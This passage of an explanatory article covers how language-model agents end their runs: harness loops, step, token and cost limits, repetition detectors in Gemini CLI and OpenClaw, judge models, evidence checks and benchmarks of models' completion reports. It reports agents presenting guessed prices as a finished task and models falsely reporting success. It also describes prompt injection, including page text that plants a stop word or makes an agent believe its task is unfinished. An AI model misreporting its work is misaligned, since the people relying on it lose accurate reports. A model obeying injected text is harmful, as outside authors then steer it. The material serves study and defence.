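# When autonomous language-model agents stop: fixed rules, model judgement and prompt injection

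## How does a language-model agent's run come to an end?

A language-model agent is a software system in which a large language model works on a task over many steps. At each step the model can call a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, and it reads the result before producing its next output. People use agents for tasks that a single reply cannot complete, such as repairing a program or answering a question that takes twenty searches. A chatbot's turn ends when the model finishes its answer, and the user then types another message. An agent that works unattended has no user to reply to it, and there is more it could try after almost every tool result, so the system needs some way to determine whether the run continues.

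*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), a paper on checking agents' claims to have finished, separates choosing the next action from judging whether the agent has already done enough. If the agent stops too late, each extra step uses another model call and can compound the risk. If it stops too early, the user is left with part of a job, sometimes with no sign that the rest is missing.

### The loop

The ordinary code around the model is the harness. It runs the loop, executes the tool calls and can end the run. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, documents the cycle for its Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents:

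1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model produces output, which can be text, one or more tool calls, or both.
3. The harness runs any tool calls and adds the results to the conversation.
4. The harness calls the model again, and the cycle repeats.
5. When the model produces output with no tool call in it, the loop ends and the harness returns the text as the result.

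One pass through this cycle is a step (Anthropic's word is "turn"). Anthropic gives the example of a request to fix some failing tests. In the first step, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads two files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth, it writes that it has fixed the bug, and the harness ends the run because this output contains no tool call. The harness would also have ended the run if the model had written that sentence after the first step, with three tests still failing.

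So the decision to stop or continue comes between one output and the next model call. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the program that runs the loop in its Copilot command-line agent as "purely mechanical" and says the model decides when to stop. A harness can also count steps, add up the cost or call a second model at that point to decide whether to continue. Without an effective limit, the loop can run indefinitely, a fault that *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) looks for in real projects.

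### Ten suppliers, ten prices

Suppose a purchasing clerk gives an agent a list of ten supplier websites and asks for a table of what each charges for the same pump. The agent makes one tool call per step and needs two steps per supplier, one to find the product page and one to open it. If nothing goes wrong, the run takes 21 steps, and the agent writes the table in the last one.

That run could end in several ways. The agent may deliver ten correct prices and stop. If the harness has a limit of 15 steps, the run ends partway through the eighth supplier. The agent may also stop by accident. For example, after the seventh price it may write that it will continue with the remaining three suppliers, but include no tool call, so the harness treats the message as the final answer. It may produce a table that looks complete but contains three guessed prices. If the ninth website never loads, the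 agent may keep requesting it until someone notices the bill and stops the run.

Two errors are possible. A false halt is a run that ends while there is still work the agent could safely do. A missed halt is a run that continues even though the agent has finished, can get no further or would do harm by going on.

| | The run ends | The run continues |
|---|---|---|
| Work remains and the agent could safely do it | False halt: the step limit cuts in after seven prices | Correct: the agent opens the eighth website |
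| The run should end | Correct: the agent delivers ten prices, or nine and a note that one site is down | Missed halt: the agent keeps reloading the dead site |

The table with three guesses is a premature completion, a worse kind of false halt in which the agent reports an unfinished task as done. When a run hits the step limit in Anthropic's kit, the harness returns an error type and no final answer, so the clerk's software can detect that something is missing. But when the model ends the run normally, the harness returns a success, and the basic loop doesn't check the table against the websites.

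### Four kinds of stop

A stopping condition is any test whose outcome ends an agent's run. It helps to sort these tests by what evaluates them and who can write their input.

| Kind of stop | What evaluates the condition | Who can write its input |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based stop | Code, using a fixed threshold or pattern | For a counter or a clock, only the harness; for a pattern in text, whoever produces the text |
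| Self-judged stop | The working model | The developer, the user, the model itself through its earlier output, and anyone whose text the tools bring in |
| Judge model | A second model call, separate from the working agent | The working agent, and outside authors too if the harness passes on tool results |
| Evidence check | Code, using recorded results | The agent writes the claim and the harness keeps the record, but outside sources supply the content of the results |

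A fixed rule can end an agent's run. Microsoft's *Termination*, a guide to the company's AutoGen framework for teams of agents, lists eleven built-in stopping conditions, including limits on messages, tokens (the units of text that models process) and running time. Another condition lets code outside the run end it, for instance when a person presses a stop button. A supplier's website can use up the agent's time by slowing it down, but text on the site cannot change the clock.

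A self-judged stop happens because the working model's output states or implies that the task is finished. Making no tool call is one way of implying it. GitHub's Copilot distinguishes this from an explicit declaration. Its harness always emits a signal when the loop ends, which means only that the agent has stopped processing. The model can also choose to send a separate signal, "task_complete". In the autonomous mode, if the loop ends without that signal, the harness inserts a message telling the model that it has not yet marked the task as complete and should keep working, then restarts the loop. This would get the agent that stopped by accident after seven prices working again, but it would not fix the guessed prices, because the model that guessed them also decides when to declare the task complete.

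A judge model is a separate model call that decides when the run ends. Microsoft's guide pairs a writing agent with a critic instructed to comment on every message and answer APPROVE once the writer has dealt with its comments. The critic can make mistakes too. In one of Microsoft's sample conversations, which used GPT-4o, now an old model, the critic objects that the first line of a haiku, "Gentle rain whispers", has four syllables, when it has five. The writer revises the poem unnecessarily, and the critic approves the new version in the next run.

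In an evidence check, a deterministic program, rather than either model, decides whether the task is complete. *When May an Agent Stop?* proposes a design in which the agent submits a certificate, a structured claim that it has completed the task. The program compares the certificate with a trusted statement of what the task requires and with a ledger of results that cannot be changed once recorded. For the pump prices, the certificate might link each price to the stored copy of the page it came from, and the program would confirm that there are ten different suppliers, that each page loaded and that each price appears where the agent reported finding it. The program would reject three guessed prices with no page to support them, but it would accept a false price that a supplier had published, because it checks only what the agent found and has no independent data on the pump market.

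Many harnesses combine several kinds of stopping condition. Microsoft's example ends when the critic writes APPROVE or after ten messages, whichever comes first. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) checks its signals in a fixed order, with those that need little computation before the more computationally demanding measure of answer quality. An unconditional fail-safe comes last and guarantees that the loop terminates.

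A tripwire halts a run because its content or actions look dangerous, whatever the state of the task. This purpose doesn't determine the kind of stop, since either code or a model can evaluate the tripwire. *Running agents*, OpenAI's guide to its Agents SDK, uses the same term and describes two such checks. One covers incoming messages before the agent processes them, the other covers the final response before delivery, and either can raise an exception.

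### When the form of a rule misleads

AutoGen has a stopping condition that ends a run when a given text, such as the word TERMINATE, appears in a message. In form, this rule is as fixed as a step limit, because the code compares two strings and always gives the same result for the same message. But the developer has typically instructed a model to write the word when the work is done, so the stop is in effect self-judged. The model decides when to stop, and the code reliably carries out that decision. The APPROVE rule uses the same code, but a judge model makes the decision.

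In some designs, outside text may be enough to end a run without a decision by any model. Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions*, the technical reference for these stops, describes an optional list of agents whose messages count towards the word match. By default there is no list. According to Microsoft's *Agents*, a standard AutoGen assistant that has run a tool returns the tool's raw output as its own response by default. If the word match covers these responses as it covers other messages, a supplier's page containing TERMINATE would end the run as soon as the agent fetched it. A page of legal conditions in capital letters could do so by accident. Restricting the match to the assistant's messages would not help, because the page text arrives under the assistant's name.

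Microsoft's guides describe two settings that make it harder for a web page to end a run by containing the stop word. A developer can have the model summarise tool output before it is sent as a message, so that the rule checks the summary instead of the page's own text. A developer can also end the run when a particular function is executed, instead of when a word appears. A web page cannot execute the function itself, but its text might still lead the model to call it.

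Prompt injection is text placed in a web page, a tool result or another source that a model reads and treats as an instruction. It works because a language model takes in its developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched page as one sequence of text. Labels mark where each part comes from, but nothing in the model strictly prevents a sentence in the page from having the effect of a command. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent and only has to put text where the agent will read it. A product review may be enough. On one of the ten supplier sites, a line could claim that the price list continues on further pages and that any comparison without them is incomplete. If the agent accepts this and keeps going, the attack is termination poisoning, which is prompt injection that makes an agent treat its task as unfinished. A line stating that the remaining suppliers have closed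 could cause a false halt in the same way. Self-judged stops and judge models are both vulnerable because they rely on a model to evaluate the stopping condition. A step counter is not, although an injected instruction can make the agent waste its steps.

### What seventeen frameworks do

An agent framework is a library that supplies a ready-made harness, so many agents inherit its default way of stopping. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveys seventeen widely used frameworks as background to experiments on how reliably models report their own progress. The survey covers how each framework's loop is set to continue or stop after a turn, and where the signal that determines this comes from. The frameworks were chosen to cover the ecosystem, not at random.

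Wang and colleagues defined three families of stopping mechanism before collecting any evidence. In the "runtime-owned" family, framework code decides when to stop based on structured state or a cap on iterations or budget. In the "model-emitted" family, the harness acts on a signal the model generated. "Hybrid" frameworks offer more than one of these. Every entry needed a primary source, a verbatim quotation and an access date. If one was missing, they recorded the evidence as incomplete rather than guessing.

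In normal use, thirteen of the seventeen rely on a signal from the model to end a run, three leave the ending to the runtime, and one remains incomplete. The recorded rules fall into the following groups.

| What ends a run in normal use | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| The model's output contains no tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph (its prebuilt agent), LangChain, Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
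| The model calls a dedicated finishing tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT (classic version) |
| A marker appears in generated text | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| The model gives a signal of undocumented form | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| Framework code reaches an end state or a cap | LlamaIndex Workflows, Semantic Kernel, Dify |
| No documented rule for normal completion | CrewAI |

In smolagents, the agent has to return its result through a tool named "final_answer". CAMEL ends its loop when a message contains the string CAMEL_TASK_DONE. MetaGPT's loop runs until "the role thinks it is time to stop" or it reaches a cap on iterations. None of the recorded defaults checks for evidence that the task is complete, although a developer could build such a check in LlamaIndex or Dify, where developers define the events and conditions that end a run. But if a Dify condition tests a variable filled in by a model,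 the model would again decide when to stop.

The vendors' documentation supports the survey's entries for the larger frameworks. Anthropic's loop ends at the first output without a tool call, as in the survey. In OpenAI's newer guide of the same name, the loop returns a result once the model gives a final answer with no more tool work, which is a looser wording of the survey's rule. The examples in AutoGen's guide include the word match. GitHub's Copilot, which is not among the seventeen surveyed, also loops for as long as the model requests tools.

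Wang and colleagues claim prevalence only within their selection, at two points in time, and they note that defaults change, so thirteen out of seventeen is not an estimate of how most agents stop. Nor are all the entries independent, since LangGraph and LangChain come from one company and AutoGen and Semantic Kernel from another. Still, the pattern is strong enough to affect how one reads a phrase like "the agent has a termination condition". Wang and colleagues point out that *When Agents Do Not Stop*, which analyses agent code, does not count an exit that depends on the model as a bound.

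They then examined the same question in five systems that ship inside products for voice, home automation and coding, this time by reading the source code. All five check for tool calls, and none relies on a marker word. In Pipecat, a voice framework, the harness does not call the model again if a tool returns an empty result, so a tool's output can also end the run. In the coding agent OpenHands, a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to FINISHED, which the code defines as having completed the task. Another part of the program uses a separate status, STUCK, for runs that cannot proceed. OpenHands would therefore record the agent that wrote "three suppliers remain" as having finished.

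Several of these systems also cap the length of a run in case the model doesn't end it. Home Assistant, the home-automation system, allows 10 rounds of tool calls, the Vercel AI SDK stops after 20 steps by default, and OpenHands permits 500 iterations. If each cap counted steps as the pump example does, Home Assistant's would end the run after five suppliers. Vercel's would end it one step short, with all ten prices collected but the table unwritten. The OpenHands cap would let the clerk's agent reload a dead website several hundred times.

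## How do fixed rules stop an agent, and when are they wrong?

A high cap, such as the 500 iterations in OpenHands, stops a stuck agent late because it only counts the agent's steps and doesn't check what they did. A harness can stop a stuck agent sooner by comparing the agent's recent actions or results with earlier ones and treating repetition as a sign that the agent may be stuck. Unlike a counter, this check can mistake useful repetition for a loop. It can also miss a loop in which every step looks slightly different.

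### Limits on steps, tokens, money and time

A step limit is a single integer. The harness counts each pass through the loop and ends the run when the count reaches that number. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, describes an agent that limits one part of its bug-fixing workflow to 30 steps and the part that reproduces bugs to 150. These limits guarantee that the agent's loops end.

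A step limit won't stop an agent if a step never finishes. When a tool call hangs, the step count stops rising, so the harness also needs a timer that runs independently of the loop. But the timer can wrongly stop the agent when a website is slow.

Token use grows faster than step count because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If each step adds *c* tokens, the model has read *c* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens after *n* steps. With 2,000 tokens added per step, the model reads 462,000 tokens in the 21-step pump run. In a run ten times as long, it reads about 44 million, nearly a hundred times as many, unless the harness shortens the conversation. So a token limit tracks cost better than a step limit does in long runs.

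A spending limit is the most direct protection against a large bill. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reported that the model sometimes kept calling a tool for hours, in some cases for 37, even though each call succeeded. One day, the developer's app made 83 calls to the model and cost more than £400, nearly £5 per call. If this one user's account is accurate, a limit of 100 calls a day would not have stopped the spending, but a limit of £20 would have, provided the harness could add up the cost as it went.

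None of these limits separates useful work from waste. A limit of 100 steps lets the pump run finish, but it also leaves room for 79 useless steps. A limit still caps the run, even when injected text keeps the agent going.

### Counting repeated calls

The longest run in *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents doing office work in simulated workspaces, had 179 steps. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. It made an empty call to the terminal at every step from 152 to 178. A rule that ended the run after five identical calls in a row would have stopped it at step 156.

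To apply such a rule, the harness writes the tool's name and arguments in a standard form, so that differences in spacing don't matter. It then runs this text through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same text. It counts how often that fingerprint occurs among recent calls and acts when the count reaches a threshold.

Under the formal definition in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a loop exists at step *t* if two calls *i* and *j*, with *i* < *j* ≤ *t*, have the same hash and are at most *W* steps apart. Taken literally, this counts the first repeat within *W* steps as a loop, which would be far too strict for most work. But the guide's description in words lets the developer choose how many repeats to allow.

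Here are two versions of the rule applied by hand to the end of the clerk's run, both with a threshold of three. One counts identical calls in a row, and the other counts identical calls among the last six.

| Step | Tool call | Result | Identical calls in a row | Identical calls among the last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for supplier 8's pump | A link | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Open supplier 8's product page | A price | 1 | 1 |
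| 3 | Search for supplier 9's pump | A link | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Open supplier 9's product page | Timeout | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Open supplier 9's product page | Timeout | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | Search for supplier 9's pump | The same link | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | Open supplier 9's product page | Timeout | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | Search for supplier 9's pump | The same link | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | Open supplier 9's product page | Timeout | 1 | 4 |

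The count over six calls reaches the threshold at step 7. The count of calls in a row resets to 1 whenever the agent switches between searching and opening, so it never reaches three while the agent alternates. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for defects in how coding agents work, treats this A-B-A-B pattern as a defect separate from simple duplication. Code can detect it by checking whether each call matches the one two steps earlier. In the table, the agent completes two full rounds of the pattern at step 8.

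Detecting longer cycles requires a longer window. If an agent repeats a cycle of *p* different calls, the window must cover at least (*k* − 1) × *p* + 1 steps to include *k* occurrences of the same call. A window of six with a threshold of three catches cycles of two calls but misses cycles of three. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector with a window of 20 calls and a threshold of three, which catches cycles of up to nine calls. Its developers added it after they saw agents repeatedly read a non-existent file, a pattern that their existing step counters were "too coarse to catch". When it fires, it warns and then pauses to ask the user whether the agent may proceed.

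### When repetition is the right thing to do

Suppose the tenth supplier prepares its price list on request. The agent opens the page and finds a message that the list will be ready shortly, so it waits a minute and opens the page again. This is called polling, and it is the correct way to handle a slow job. If the list takes six minutes, the three-call rule ends the run a few minutes too early, with only nine prices collected, even though nothing has gone wrong.

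An obvious fix is to compare results as well as calls. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a looping action as a call that the agent has made before, with the same arguments and the same result. In one of its examples, an agent counting clusters of servers on a grid asks three times for an unvisited server without marking the one it received as visited. It gets the same coordinates each time, so the last two calls add nothing. If the result had changed, the call would not count as looping, however often the agent had made it.

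For the tenth supplier, this repair works only if the waiting page changes. A queue position that falls from four to three to two gives a different result at each visit, but a page that shows the same sentence until the list is ready gives the same repeated result as a dead end. Whoever writes the supplier's page therefore affects whether the rule fires, even though plain code evaluates the rule.

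*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on tests of agents, defines repetitive action as calling the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more turns in a row. One of its examples is an agent that typed HEAD NORTH three times. If that command moves a character through a game, each move might reach a different room, so here too the calls alone can't show whether the agent was stuck.

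*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) has figures on how often repetition and failure go together. It counts a step as repeated if the agent takes an action in a given state for at least the third time. The same model, Jev-1.13.0, attempted three sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Runs | Runs with a repeated step | Of those, failed | Of those, succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home) | 134 | 44 | 30 | 14 |
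| MapReader | 100 | 64 | 61 | 3 |
| Cooking | 100 | 51 | 44 | 7 |

A rule that ended each run at the first repeated step would have stopped 159 runs, 24 of which went on to succeed. The rule would have been wrong in almost a third of the runs it stopped in ALFWorld and about one in twenty in MapReader. The model and the rule were the same in both, so a threshold that works well on one kind of task won't necessarily work on another. The paper instead uses repetition as a signal that the agent needs help, because giving help by mistake does less harm than ending the run by mistake.

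### When a stuck agent never repeats itself

Now suppose the agent responds to supplier 9's dead page by adding a page number to the address, trying page 1, then page 2, and so on. Twenty calls produce twenty different fingerprints and twenty timeouts. Every version of the repeated-call rule misses this, and so does the *DeLoop* definition, which requires both the call and the result to match. The agent evades the detector unintentionally, because it tries variations when something fails.

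A no-progress test checks the effects of an agent's calls and ignores the calls themselves. Twenty timeouts in a row are easy to detect if the error messages are identical. If each message includes the time or a request number, the code has to remove those details before comparing the messages. Test runs pose the same problem because their output often includes how long they took. According to a comment in the code of *atomcode-core 4.23.1*, a library for coding agents, a rule requiring identical output would never fire on repeated test runs for this reason. The library therefore also blocks a call after a fixed number of identical requests, whatever the output. This stops an agent that keeps rerunning the same failing test, but it again risks blocking legitimate polling.

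For coding work, the harness can check whether any files have changed. This would be a poor test for the clerk's agent, which may read twenty pages before it writes anything. An agent can also easily pass the test by accident, for example by adding a line to a log at every step.

Another approach is to define progress for a single activity. *IACDM* (2026), a method for developing software with AI, counts consecutive failing test runs with no recorded diagnosis between them, and blocks the next run once the count passes a small threshold. A passing run or a written diagnosis that names the cause resets the count. Ordinary debugging, in which each attempt follows from a new explanation, can therefore continue indefinitely. The paper acknowledges that the threshold does not come from data. Also, if the agent records the diagnosis itself, it will never trigger the rule as long as it names a new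 wrong cause every time.

### How Gemini CLI detects loops

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, combines several of these rules. An interface file in its public code describes a service that monitors tool calls and the text the model writes, and periodically uses a model to check whether the agent is in a loop (Google, 2025).

For tool calls, the service stores a key for the last call and counts how many times the call is repeated. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, gives the threshold as five identical calls. Because the service keeps only the last key, an agent that alternates between two calls, as in the table above, would presumably never reach the threshold.

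For text, the service cuts the model's output into fixed-length chunks and hashes each one. If two hashes match, it compares the chunks themselves, because different texts can share a hash. It reports a loop when the same chunk has appeared a set number of times (ten, according to Barbaste and colleagues), on average no more than five chunk lengths apart. It skips code blocks, where repetitive lines are normal.

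Two complaints about Cursor, a coding tool, show how repeated text can mislead a loop detector. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user reports asking for the internet address 2001:db8::1 in binary, which has 98 zeros in a row. Cursor cut the answer off as a repeating response. In *False positive loop detection when using custom model (qwen3-coder-plus)*, another user reports that Cursor stopped an agent whose model wrote similar reasoning before each of many different tool calls, although the work was progressing.

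The periodic model check is there for loops that have no exact repetition. It had false alarms too. In January 2026, SandyTao520 (2026), a contributor to Gemini CLI, added a setting that turns loop detection off, because the service sometimes flagged productive repetition. Then, in a change merged on 2 March, SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, addressed the model check itself. It had been flagging legitimate batch work, such as adding a header to many files, and the pull request gives four reasons:

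- The checking model received only the recent turns and not the user's request, so it had no way to know that the user had asked for the repetition.
- Its instructions used vague phrases such as "a decent number of times", and their exception for gradual progress covered only edits to a single file.
- The check began at turn 30 and then ran every 3 turns, which was too early and too frequent for complex tasks.
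- The instructions did not tell the model to compare arguments, so opening ten different files looked like the same action ten times.

The new version gives the checking model the user's request and tells it to compare arguments. The check starts at turn 40 and by default repeats every 10 turns, so a loop that the code-based rules miss can now run for 40 turns before the first check. The pull request includes no false-alarm rate from before or after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Barbaste and colleagues, who studied releases from July 2026, still give the starting point as turn 30. Either the value has changed back or their figure is out of date.

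Google's automated code reviewer warned that giving the user's request to the model that makes the decision could allow prompt injection. The contributor put tags around the request to separate it from the instructions, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Another change, aishaneeshah's *feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback*, replaced the immediate stop with a warning. When a loop is first detected, the harness now interrupts the model, tells it that it may be in a loop and asks it to confirm that it is making progress. The run then continues, and the warning turn counts towards any turn limit. A second detection ends the run, even if it comes from a different detector. One false alarm no longer ends a long batch job, but two still do, because the count resets only when the user enters a new prompt.

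Some false alarms involve no repetition. In *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection*, LyalinDotCom described how Gemini CLI showed its loop warning during a single slow search through a large folder, apparently because the search had run for a long time without output.

### Warning, blocking and stopping

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works through several messaging channels, allows far more repetition before it acts. According to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, the harness keeps a record of the last 30 tool calls. It warns when a pattern reaches 10 repeats and blocks further calls at 20 if there is no progress. A general circuit breaker trips at 30. The harness has separate detectors for repeated calls, polling and alternation. Repeated calls with the same arguments produce a warning, but the harness blocks them only if the results are also identical. When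 comparing the results of terminal commands, it ignores details such as duration and process number.

All of this is off by default. OpenClaw recommends it for smaller models and considers it rarely necessary for the strongest ones. A narrower guard is on unless the user explicitly disables loop detection. It applies after compaction, when the harness shortens a conversation that has become too long for the model. An agent may then repeat what it was doing before. The guard ends the run if the agent's next three calls have the same tool, arguments and result.

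Barbaste and colleagues report on two further harnesses, Hermes and Pi, and the four differ widely.

| Harness | First response to identical calls | Stronger response | Default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Warns the model at 5 | Ends the run at the second detection | On |
| OpenClaw | Warns at 10 | Blocks calls at 20, circuit breaker at 30 | Off, except after compaction |
| Hermes | Warns at 2 | Halts at 8 | Hard stop off |
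| Pi | None | None | No loop detection and no turn limit |

If the tenth supplier's waiting page stays the same for twelve minutes and the agent checks it once a minute, Gemini CLI interrupts the agent at the fifth visit. OpenClaw, with detection switched on, warns it at the tenth visit and lets it finish. If the site is down, OpenClaw's higher thresholds allow up to fifteen extra reloads before it blocks the call. The sources include no measurements showing which thresholds work better.

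Where a harness runs the rule also matters. Qwen Code, a coding agent derived from Gemini CLI, ran its stop for identical calls in the terminal interface. In June 2026, he-yufeng (2026) proposed moving it into the core loop, where it would run even if a user tired of false alarms had turned off the less exact detectors.

A warning helps only if the model responds to it. *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs DNA-sequencing analyses with open models, uses a similar warning. It sent the warning 14 times in 6 sessions, and the loop ended 12 times. The other two runs continued until they reached the cap on calls. The sample is small, and it is not known how many loops would have ended without a warning. A further test used a simulated model programmed to stop when warned, so it confirms that the code works but not how real models behave.

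Blocking a repeated call does not end the run. *DeLoop* reports that a duplicate blocker barely changes how often the agent proposes repeats. The blocker also saves no model computation, because the model has already produced the call by the time the harness rejects it. A blocked agent can stay stuck and use almost as much computation as an unblocked one, so the harness still needs a limit that ends the run.

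### Stopping when drafts no longer change

Some agents revise a text instead of exploring websites or files, and for them a no-progress test can compare successive drafts. Sahil Shrivastava studied such a test in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*. One model writes an answer, another criticises it, and the writer revises. An embedding model turns each draft into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Code then computes the distance between draft *t* and the one before it:

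distance = 1 − cos(*e*ₜ, *e*ₜ₋₁)

Here *e*ₜ is the list of numbers for draft *t*, and the cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Two drafts with the same meaning have a distance near 0. The loop ends after two consecutive distances below 0.06.

One yes-or-no test question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The first four drafts had 16, 82, 110 and 162 words, and the distances between successive drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007. The rule stopped the loop at the fourth draft, which was ten times as long as the first but hardly different in meaning from the second.

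The paper proves that the loop always ends within its maximum number of rounds, whatever the drafts contain, even if someone writes them to defeat the rule. The proof relies only on the unconditional fail-safe, a counter that rises by one each round, and does not use the distance measure. Shrivastava had earlier claimed a stronger result, that revision must converge on a single fixed answer, but withdrew it because nothing shows that each revision brings the drafts closer together. The remaining claim is a conjecture that the distances tend to shrink. In the tests they shrank on average, but they fell at every round in only about 5% of runs.

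The tests used 60 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, wrote the drafts, critiqued them and scored their quality. Shrivastava generated six rounds for each question once and applied every stopping rule to the same drafts, so chance variation in the writing could not cause differences between rules. The sixth drafts had an average quality score of 0.670 on a scale from 0 to 1.

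| When the loop stops | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| After three drafts | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| After two small distances | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| When the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Distances, critic and quality scores combined | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| At the best draft, chosen in hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

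The distance rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. A fixed limit of three drafts saved more, and keeping the first draft used the fewest tokens and scored highest of the practical options. The distance rule can't stop before the third draft because it needs two distances between drafts. These results support stopping early on short factual questions, but they don't show that measuring changes in meaning works better than setting a lower limit on drafts. The critic never approved a draft before the last round. The combined rule used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds because it called the judge after every draft.

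The hindsight result suggests that there is often a much better draft that none of the rules selects. Part of that gap may be noise, because the judge's scores vary a good deal and picking the highest of several noisy scores would raise the average even if all the drafts were equally good. A test on long documents, where revision adds material, could also give different results. A writer that has settled on a wrong answer also stops changing it, so stability can't be used to check whether an answer is correct.

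### A limit has to cover the whole loop

A step limit can fail to end a run if it applies only to each attempt. Suppose the clerk's harness gives the agent 30 steps to fill in the price table, then passes the table to a checking program that starts the agent again if a price is missing. Supplier 9's site is down, so every table fails the check. Because the number of attempts has no limit, the run continues for as long as the site is down. A limit of three attempts would hold the total to 90 steps.

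*When Agents Do Not Stop*, by Xinyi Hou and three colleagues, reports a search for faults of this kind. One case comes from bisheng, an open-source project whose code wraps calls to a model from the company Moonshot. An outer loop calls the model as long as its replies end with a request for a tool. An inner loop goes through the requested tools. For a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the conversation. For any other tool, it executes a "break", a command that leaves a loop.

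That command exits only the inner loop. The outer loop's condition still holds, so the code calls the model again. If the first requested tool was not a web search, nothing has been added to the conversation, and the model receives the same input as before. The run ends only if the model stops requesting tools. A programmer glancing at this code would see an exit, but it doesn't end the outer loop, which makes the paid model calls.

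To find such cases at scale, the team built IAL-Scan, a program that analyses code without running it. It works as follows:

1. It extracts the loops, retries, model calls, tool calls and limits from a project, and translates the functions of eight agent frameworks into common terms.
2. It links these elements in a graph and finds the cycles, including those that a framework creates without any visible loop in the project's own code.
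3. It keeps the cycles that can repeatedly reach a costly operation or keep adding to the stored conversation.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the entire cycle.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, discards candidates that look harmless, and the researchers review the rest by hand.

Hou and colleagues ran it on 6,549 GitHub projects, chosen as applications rather than tutorials or frameworks. The static analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced these to 74 alerts. The researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The other six were false alarms, where an effective limit existed but was hard to find in the code, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

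In 26 of the 68 loops, the decision to stop depended on the model, and in 28, a tool's result could trigger another retry. These categories overlap, and some loops have no exit at all. In one confirmed case, a virtual assistant from NVIDIA responds to each empty reply by adding a message that asks for "a real output" and calling the model again. Retries have no cap, so a model that kept returning empty replies would keep the loop running and lengthen the conversation each time. In another case, a project called LiteRAG asks a model for a plan until the code can parse it, and discards the error whenever parsing fails.

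"Confirmed" here means that the researchers read the code and found a costly cycle with no effective limit, not that anyone watched the agent run forever. Many of these loops may end quickly because the model usually gives a usable reply. The 47 projects are also fewer than 1% of the sample, so the fault may be rare.

That share is a lower bound, however. IAL-Scan examines only loops that are visible in the structure of the code, so it would not report an agent that repeats steps without progress but stays within a generous limit. It also missed some loops of the kind it was built to find. The researchers had a coding agent and a plain language model search the same 264 projects, then reviewed 239 places that these had flagged and IAL-Scan had not. Seven were real unbounded loops, including tool-call loops that developers had written by hand and conversations between several agents with no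 effective limit on turns. The researchers did not run this second search on the other 6,285 projects, where IAL-Scan had found no candidates.

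## How well do models judge that their own task is finished?

A model that judges its own progress can consider what the user asked for, which a step counter ignores. If the clerk wants two suppliers instead of ten, the agent can finish in five steps without anyone changing a limit. If a site is down, the agent can note the missing price and move on. If a page says a price list will appear in six minutes, the agent can keep checking it, even though a rule against repeated calls might end the run.

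All of this depends on the model recognising when the task is finished. It can go wrong in three ways:

- The agent doesn't know the state of the task. It copies the price of a different pump from supplier 6 and counts that supplier as done.
- The agent knows the state but doesn't report it. It writes in its notes that the sixth price is for the wrong pump, then delivers the table as complete.
- The agent continues after giving the answer. It delivers ten correct prices and starts opening the websites again.

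*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts such failures by what is visible in the log. "Premature termination" means stopping before the task is complete, "termination miss" means continuing after it is complete, and a "step loop" means repeating earlier steps without a reason. These labels describe when a run ended but not why. A premature stop can come from a wrong picture of the task or from a missing signal, and better information would fix only the wrong picture.

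### Finishing a task and recognising the finish

A benchmark that records only success or failure can't separate these cases, but VIGIL, introduced in *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), can. The agent moves through a simulated house, seen in first-person images, to do a task such as finding a lamp and turning it on. The agent gets no message confirming that an action worked. It has to end each episode with a report such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed", and code compares this report with the hidden state of the house.

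Each model gets two scores. *W* is the share of episodes in which the goal holds at the end. *B* is the share in which the goal holds and the agent also reports correctly. The gap, *W* − *B*, is therefore the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but did not report it correctly. Chen and colleagues ran 20 models on 1,000 episodes, and these five show the range:

| Model | Goal reached (*W*) | Reached and correctly reported (*B*) | Reporting errors, as a share of all episodes |
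|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | False report: 24.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | False report: 37.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | No report before the steps ran out: 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | False report: 54.0% |
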